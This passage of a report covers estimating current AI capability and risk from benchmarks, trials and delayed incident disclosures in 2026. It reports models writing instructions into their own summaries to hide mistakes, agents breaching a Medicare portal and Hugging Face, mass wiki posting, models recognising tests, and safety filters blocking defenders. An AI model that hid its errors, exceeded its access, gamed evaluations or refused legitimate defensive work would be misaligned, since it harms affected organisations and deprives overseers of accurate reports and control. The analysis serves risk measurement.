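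A nowcaster can reduce this error by checking what developers have released since the last reading. If nobody has released a better system, the public frontier has not moved, even if the trend suggests it has. Announcements come out at release, so they can serve as an early indicator even when scores take months. By late November 2026, for example, the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Announcements alone don't show how much the latest systems improved, and developers choose which benchmark results to include.

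### Forecasts that start from an old figure

A long-range forecast can be wrong because its starting point is out of date. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events, gave its panel an 80% time horizon of 1.5 hours as the starting point. By 8 May, METR's figure had reached 3 hours 6 minutes.

A panellist who predicted the growth rate perfectly would still have been about 50% too low at every later date, entirely because their estimate of the present was too low. With three doublings in the following year, the forecast would be 12 hours and the outcome almost 25. Anyone who later compared the two might wrongly conclude that the panellist had underestimated the pace of progress.

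Large reviews have the same difficulty because they take so long to write. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with contributions from more than 100 experts, said that AI agents could reliably complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. If "reliably" means a success rate of roughly 80%, METR's figure three months later was six times as long.

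### Unreleased models

Public data describe only the most capable public models. Anthropic finished training Model 3 in August or September 2026 and Model 4 in September or October, but Models 2, 3 and 4 were all still unreleased in early November. Outsiders learned about them because Anthropic let METR study them.

Epidemiologists estimate unreported cases from past reporting delays, and a nowcaster might similarly try to estimate the internal frontier from the usual time between training and release. This estimate would suffer from right truncation, because the systems with the longest delays have not come out yet and some never will. METR's study also covered an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company had still not released.

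Including internal models can change the apparent trend. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's current pace from about 1.7 times its earlier pace to 1.9 times. That increase is small next to METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the internal scores strengthen the case for an acceleration but leave its size uncertain.

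Even evaluators with inside access report late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date it assessed. With a doubling time of four months, the frontier would have almost doubled by then.

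Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and access to its researchers. He defended the redactions by arguing that the redacted details could help others go faster. METR's study covers only one company, so it can't show whether a rival has a better system.

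The study still changed what people believed about the present. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes how the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the researcher Paul Christiano updated their predictions after reading it. He thinks many such updates should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. But those descriptions were hard to verify, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead.

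A nowcast should specify whether it includes unreleased systems. Suppose horizons double every four months. If a developer's best internal system is three months ahead of its best public one, the internal system's horizon is about 1.7 times as long. With a six-month lead, it is about 2.8 times as long. Nobody outside the company can tell which lead is closer to the true one, so an estimate of the internal frontier needs a much wider interval than an estimate of the public one.

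### Testing an AI nowcast

A nowcast of AI capability can be scored in the same way as one of GDP, by freezing it and comparing it with the measurement published later. The target could be METR's first published measurement of the 50% time horizon, on a named version of its tasks, for the most capable system publicly available on 1 December 2026. The error in doublings is log₂(nowcast ÷ measurement), so a nowcast of 45 hours would be 0.58 doublings too high if METR measured 30. This error can be compared with those of two simple rules, one that repeats the latest published reading and one that extrapolates from it at a fixed doubling time.

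Waiting for the measurement is the difficult part, because METR may take months or skip the system, and the nowcaster should not substitute another one. A result of "at least 16 hours" also can't show whether a nowcast was good, because nowcasts of 45 hours and 200 hours would both be consistent with it.

The earlier comparison of Epoch AI's September trend with its November scores was a partial test. The best score fell inside the trend's 90% interval, but the size of the error is hard to interpret because the scale had been re-estimated.

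METR's tracker could be used to test nowcasts on past dates, since its log shows when METR added each system from March 2025 onwards. For example, carrying Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours forward by one month to March, when Claude Mythos Preview was tested, gives about 14 hours, which is a little below METR's reading but well inside its interval. The log records the correction of 3 March but not the earlier values, so a strict test would need copies of the chart saved at the time.

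Scoring a nowcast against the wrong measurement can make it look better or worse than it is. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam criticises this estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared this kind of extrapolation with records of real work inside AI companies, using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. He put that length at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times as long.

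The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do unaided in real research. It is weaker evidence about whether Todd's estimate was right on METR's own scale. METR uses self-contained tasks and times people who are new to them, whereas an employee who knows the project would often finish much faster.

The choice of success rate also matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed research tasks of different lengths. The last two rows of the table come from fitting a logistic curve of the type METR uses to each month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the midpoint of its length range on a logarithmic scale.

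| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, but the 80% horizon grew by only about 30%. A nowcast that assumed the same doubling time for both would have been badly wrong about one of them. These horizons are rough estimates, especially the 80% ones, which are far below the two-hour minimum of the tasks. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of tasks they gave agents as the models improved.

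METR's latest update makes it possible to test estimates above 16 hours, but on different tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on capabilities that matter for AI research and found these capabilities increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

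Anyone who froze a nowcast on the old tasks before 20 November has to link the old and new versions of the tasks before scoring it. The number of independent tests will also stay small. METR added eight systems to its tracker between February and May 2026, but a nowcaster who used the wrong doubling time would probably have erred in the same direction on most of them.

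## Estimating current AI risk from tests and incident reports

Capability is only one part of risk. A system that could break into a computer network may never try, and if it does try, safeguards may stop it. A risk estimate needs evidence on what systems can do, what they try to do, and how well safeguards work, but most published measurements are of capability.

### The parts of a risk estimate

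For harmful actions that nobody asked an AI system to take, the parts fit together roughly like this:

expected incidents = exposure × tendency × capability × share that safeguards miss

Exposure is the number of occasions on which something could go wrong, such as the number of tasks people give AI agents in a month. Tendency is the share of those occasions on which the system attempts something harmful. Capability is the share of attempts that would succeed if nothing stopped them.

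Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a month and attempt unauthorised access in one task out of 100,000. Half of these attempts would succeed, and safeguards stop 80% of those. The expected number of incidents is

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 a month

The answer would double if the agents became skilled enough for every attempt to succeed, but it would be ten times as large if the tendency were ten times as high as assumed. A precise capability estimate therefore doesn't help much when the tendency is poorly known.

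The same equation works for deliberate misuse if exposure is the number of harmful requests and tendency is the share of those requests that the system agrees to help with. Costa also treats dangerous capability, behavioural tendencies, refusals and monitoring after release as separate measurements.

| Part | Evidence available | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores and time horizons | Newest systems and longest tasks |
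| Tendency | A few rates from monitored training | Behaviour in unusual situations |
| Safeguards | Tests of whether systems refuse requests | Determined attackers |
| Exposure | Developers' internal records | Public figures |

OpenAI has published some evidence on tendency. During training, some models wrote instructions into their own task summaries to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. The detected rate was about seven-eighths lower for Astra, the more capable model. But the figures cover only what the monitoring caught, so a model that hid its behaviour better would also have a lower rate.

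Tendency also depends on the task. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found its agents behaved worst when they had a large computing budget and a task that might be impossible. A rate of bad behavior measured on ordinary tasks could therefore be far too low for these conditions.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

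Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that a system can do it, but a system that fails might have succeeded with better prompts, better tools or a larger computing budget. Researchers call the choice of these conditions elicitation. Since elicitation is rarely perfect, a test result is usually a lower bound on capability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, gives an example in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI normally limits each attempt at a cybersecurity task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

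AISI keeps the limit so it can compare models over time. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated network attacks and expects that more would improve performance further.

Averaging several tests does not remove this kind of error. Suppose a system could succeed 60% of the time with ideal elicitation, but three teams measure 30%, 45% and 51%. The average is 42%, which is 18 points too low. The highest result is closer, but before relying on it, an evaluator has to check that it did not come from luck, cheating or leaked answers.

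Testing a system only a few times adds statistical uncertainty. If a system fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate under those conditions could still be as high as 26% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). This limit does not account for poor elicitation.

Systems may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Repeating the test would not help, because the system could recognise it every time. A nowcaster should therefore extend the interval further above the estimate than below it, but the test results don't show how far.

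### A biology trial of mid-2025 models

Most tests measure what an AI system can do alone, but some risks depend on what people can do with its help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this from June to August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that represent steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off.

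Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They then used a statistical model to combine the results of all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps.

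AISI got a more worrying result on a different measure. AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The two findings are compatible because writing a plan does not require the practical skills to carry it out. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

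The trial's findings were already old when Hong and colleagues published them on 18 February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last quarter of the trial. By publication, Claude Opus 4.6 had been released, with an ECI score 5 points above GPT-5's. By late November, the best score was 23 points above GPT-5's.

A nowcaster can't update this result to the present the way they can use a doubling time to update an old time horizon. Only one trial of this kind and size exists, so nobody knows how the benefit to novices changes with a model's capability. People may also have become better at using AI since the trial. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The trial is good evidence that the benefit was modest in mid-2025, but weak evidence that it is still modest.

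### A cyber trend that changed twice in six months

AISI's estimates of cyber capability went out of date even faster. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, based on an 80% success rate and models released since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

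A doubling time of 8 months implies growth by a factor of 2.8 over a year, and a doubling time of 4.7 months implies a factor of 5.9. Someone who used the November estimate to plan a year's security work would have expected less than half the growth implied by the estimate three months later.

AISI checked whether the February result depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate was stable for the models available. But this check can't show how well the trend will fit the next model, which a nowcaster needs to know.

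AISI can't yet tell whether the two new models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks are too short. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit.

Capability can also change without a new release. AISI tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had completed before. A nowcaster who checks only for new model names would miss this improvement. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results provide little evidence about attacks on well-protected organisations.

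### When AI incidents happened and became public

Incident reports show what systems have done outside tests or during tests that went wrong. They reflect the combined effect of a system's tendencies, capabilities and safeguards, but they arrive late. The table gives dates for five incidents involving OpenAI's models. Dates are in 2026 unless another year is given.

| Incident | Event | OpenAI's discovery | Public disclosure | Event to disclosure |
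|---|---|---|---|---|
| File uploaded so that a model could cite it | October 2025 | 25 May | 16 September | About 11 months |
| Unauthorised use of an exposed access key | 15 May | 25 May | 16 September | 124 days |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days |
| Hugging Face, an AI platform | From 8 July | 20 July | 21 July | 13 days |
| Unrelated instructions in an unreleased model's summaries | 18 July | 9 August | 16 September | 60 days |

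The Hugging Face dates come from Forlini, and the Medicare event and discovery dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The dates for the other three come from Mediafax, The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

The date of an event can be a matter of choice. The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July, but related activity had started in May. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts from 11 July, which gives a delay of ten days instead of the 13 days counted from 8 July. The Medicare incident happened on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

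"Disclosure" can also refer to several different events. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later, and the two companies' first accounts differed. In the Medicare case, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, two weeks before the public learned of it. The email went unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

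First judgements of severity are also provisional. The Australian agency initially rated the incident as low impact. Within ten days, the prime minister had announced an investigation and expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The table contains only OpenAI cases, but this does not mean OpenAI's models are the most dangerous. A company that looks harder for incidents and publishes more of them will have a longer list than an equally risky rival. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Meta and Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months late.

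### Why the chain ladder fails on these incidents

The chain ladder uses past reporting delays to scale up an incomplete count. The reporting triangle below shows the five incidents as of the end of September 2026.

| Quarter of event | Disclosed in same quarter | One quarter later | Two quarters later | Three quarters later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| January to March 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not yet known |
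| April to June 2026 | 0 | 2 | not yet known | not yet known |
| July to September 2026 | 2 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

None of the three incidents from before July became public in the quarter it happened. The estimated share of incidents disclosed in the same quarter is therefore zero, so the estimate for July to September is 2 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

One more case would change the result completely. If one more incident from April to June had become public by the end of June, the same-quarter share would be one in three, ignoring longer delays, and the estimate for the latest quarter would be six incidents. With two such incidents instead of one, the estimate would be four. A Bayesian model would avoid dividing by zero, but with so little data its estimate would depend mostly on its starting assumptions.

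The delays in the first table seem to get shorter over time, from 11 months to a few weeks. Right truncation alone could explain this. For example, an incident from 18 July could appear in data from the end of September only if its delay was 74 days or less.

Disclosure practices have also changed. Three of the five cases became public on the same day because OpenAI published six reports with its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Those three delays reflect one company's decision about when to publish, so they are not independent observations. OpenAI described the reports as covering behaviour observed in the previous six months, but one event dates from October 2025. A count of incidents by discovery date would have put that event in the wrong year.

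OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. If OpenAI meets these targets, estimates based on past delays will overstate how many incidents have yet to be reported, as happens with disease counts when reporting speeds up.

Complex cases, including those that affect other organisations, have no fixed timetable. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* suggests that this is why the six reports did not include the Medicare incident, even though OpenAI already knew about it. More serious incidents may therefore take longer to appear, which would make the newest data understate the average severity.

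Correcting for delays cannot recover incidents that nobody finds or reports. Australian government systems did not detect the Medicare breach. Information Age reports that OpenAI found it only in a later review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Like wider testing for a disease, such a review can raise the known count even if the true number is falling.

In another case, outside researchers revealed on 4 September that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The public might never have heard of it without those researchers.

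Epidemiologists sometimes estimate the number of missed cases by comparing two lists, a method called capture–recapture. If outsiders found ten incidents and OpenAI's own monitoring had caught five of them, that would suggest OpenAI catches about half of all incidents. But the method only works if the two lists are independent. OpenAI identified its role in the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced the attack, so that case doesn't show whether OpenAI would have found it on its own.

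### What reporting deadlines can fix

An incident's total delay is the time the developer takes to discover it plus the time the developer then takes to report it. Legal deadlines mostly limit the reporting time.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers 5 days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for some other serious harms. These periods start when the developer becomes aware of the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act allows 15 days after a critical safety incident is discovered, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident.

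A 15-day reporting deadline starting at discovery would have cut the delay for the access-key incident from 124 days to 25. For the file uploaded in October 2025, it would have cut the delay only from about 11 months to about 8, because most of it came before discovery. A developer that monitors its systems poorly could meet every deadline and still report incidents very late.

Deadlines also apply only to incidents that meet a legal definition, and many smaller incidents would probably not qualify under any of these rules. According to The Next Web, OpenAI treated the wiki episode as a research finding rather than a security incident, and its leaders had known about it for weeks. Reports to regulators do not necessarily become public, so outside nowcasters may gain less from the deadlines than governments do.

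The deadlines would be more useful for nowcasting if reports had to include the date of the event, the date of its discovery and the number of agent runs the developer had checked. Analysts could then estimate the delay from event to discovery separately from the delay from discovery to report, and calculate the rate of incidents per run checked. OpenAI warns that its published cases do not show how often such behaviour occurs.

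### Acting before the risk is certain

Developers and governments often have to act before better evidence arrives. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It assigned that level on 1 September (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). In the 25 days between, the company had to decide how to treat the model without knowing its risk level.

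One approach is to act on the central estimate, taking extra precautions only if the model is more likely than not to be Critical. Another is to act on the upper end of the range. For a 90% interval, this means taking extra precautions whenever the chance that the model is Critical is above 5%.

The better choice depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the model is Critical, c the cost of precautions and L the expected loss from treating a Critical model as an ordinary one. If the precautions prevent the whole loss, they are worthwhile when

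p × L > c

The table assumes that L is 20 times c and sets c at 1.

| Chance that the model is Critical | Expected loss without precautions | Cost of precautions | Act on central estimate? | Act on upper end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | No | No |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 60% | 12 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

The two rules disagree in the middle row, where ignoring the risk costs four times as much as the precautions. With these costs, the break-even chance is 5%, so acting on the upper end is right. If the loss were only three times the cost of the precautions, the break-even chance would be 33%, and acting on the upper end would often be wasteful. Less effective precautions would also raise the break-even chance, to 10% if they prevented only half the loss in the table.

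Precautions can delay AI development. OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, according to reporting quoted by thezvi. The cyber classification was one reason, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also cited signs of misalignment in unreleased models. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the July attack with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work, and the team had to use an open-weight model instead.

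Acting on the central estimate avoids these drawbacks when the model turns out to be safe, but it leaves outsiders exposed when the estimate is too low. Since tests usually give lower bounds, it will be too low more often than too high. AI companies faced a similar choice in 2025, when several released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe a general dilemma in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable.

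Astra is a single case and OpenAI made both judgements itself, so the later classification doesn't prove that early precautions are always right. The case for acting on the upper end is strongest when precautions are temporary and better evidence is only weeks away, because a developer can end a pause when new test results arrive but can't undo an attack.
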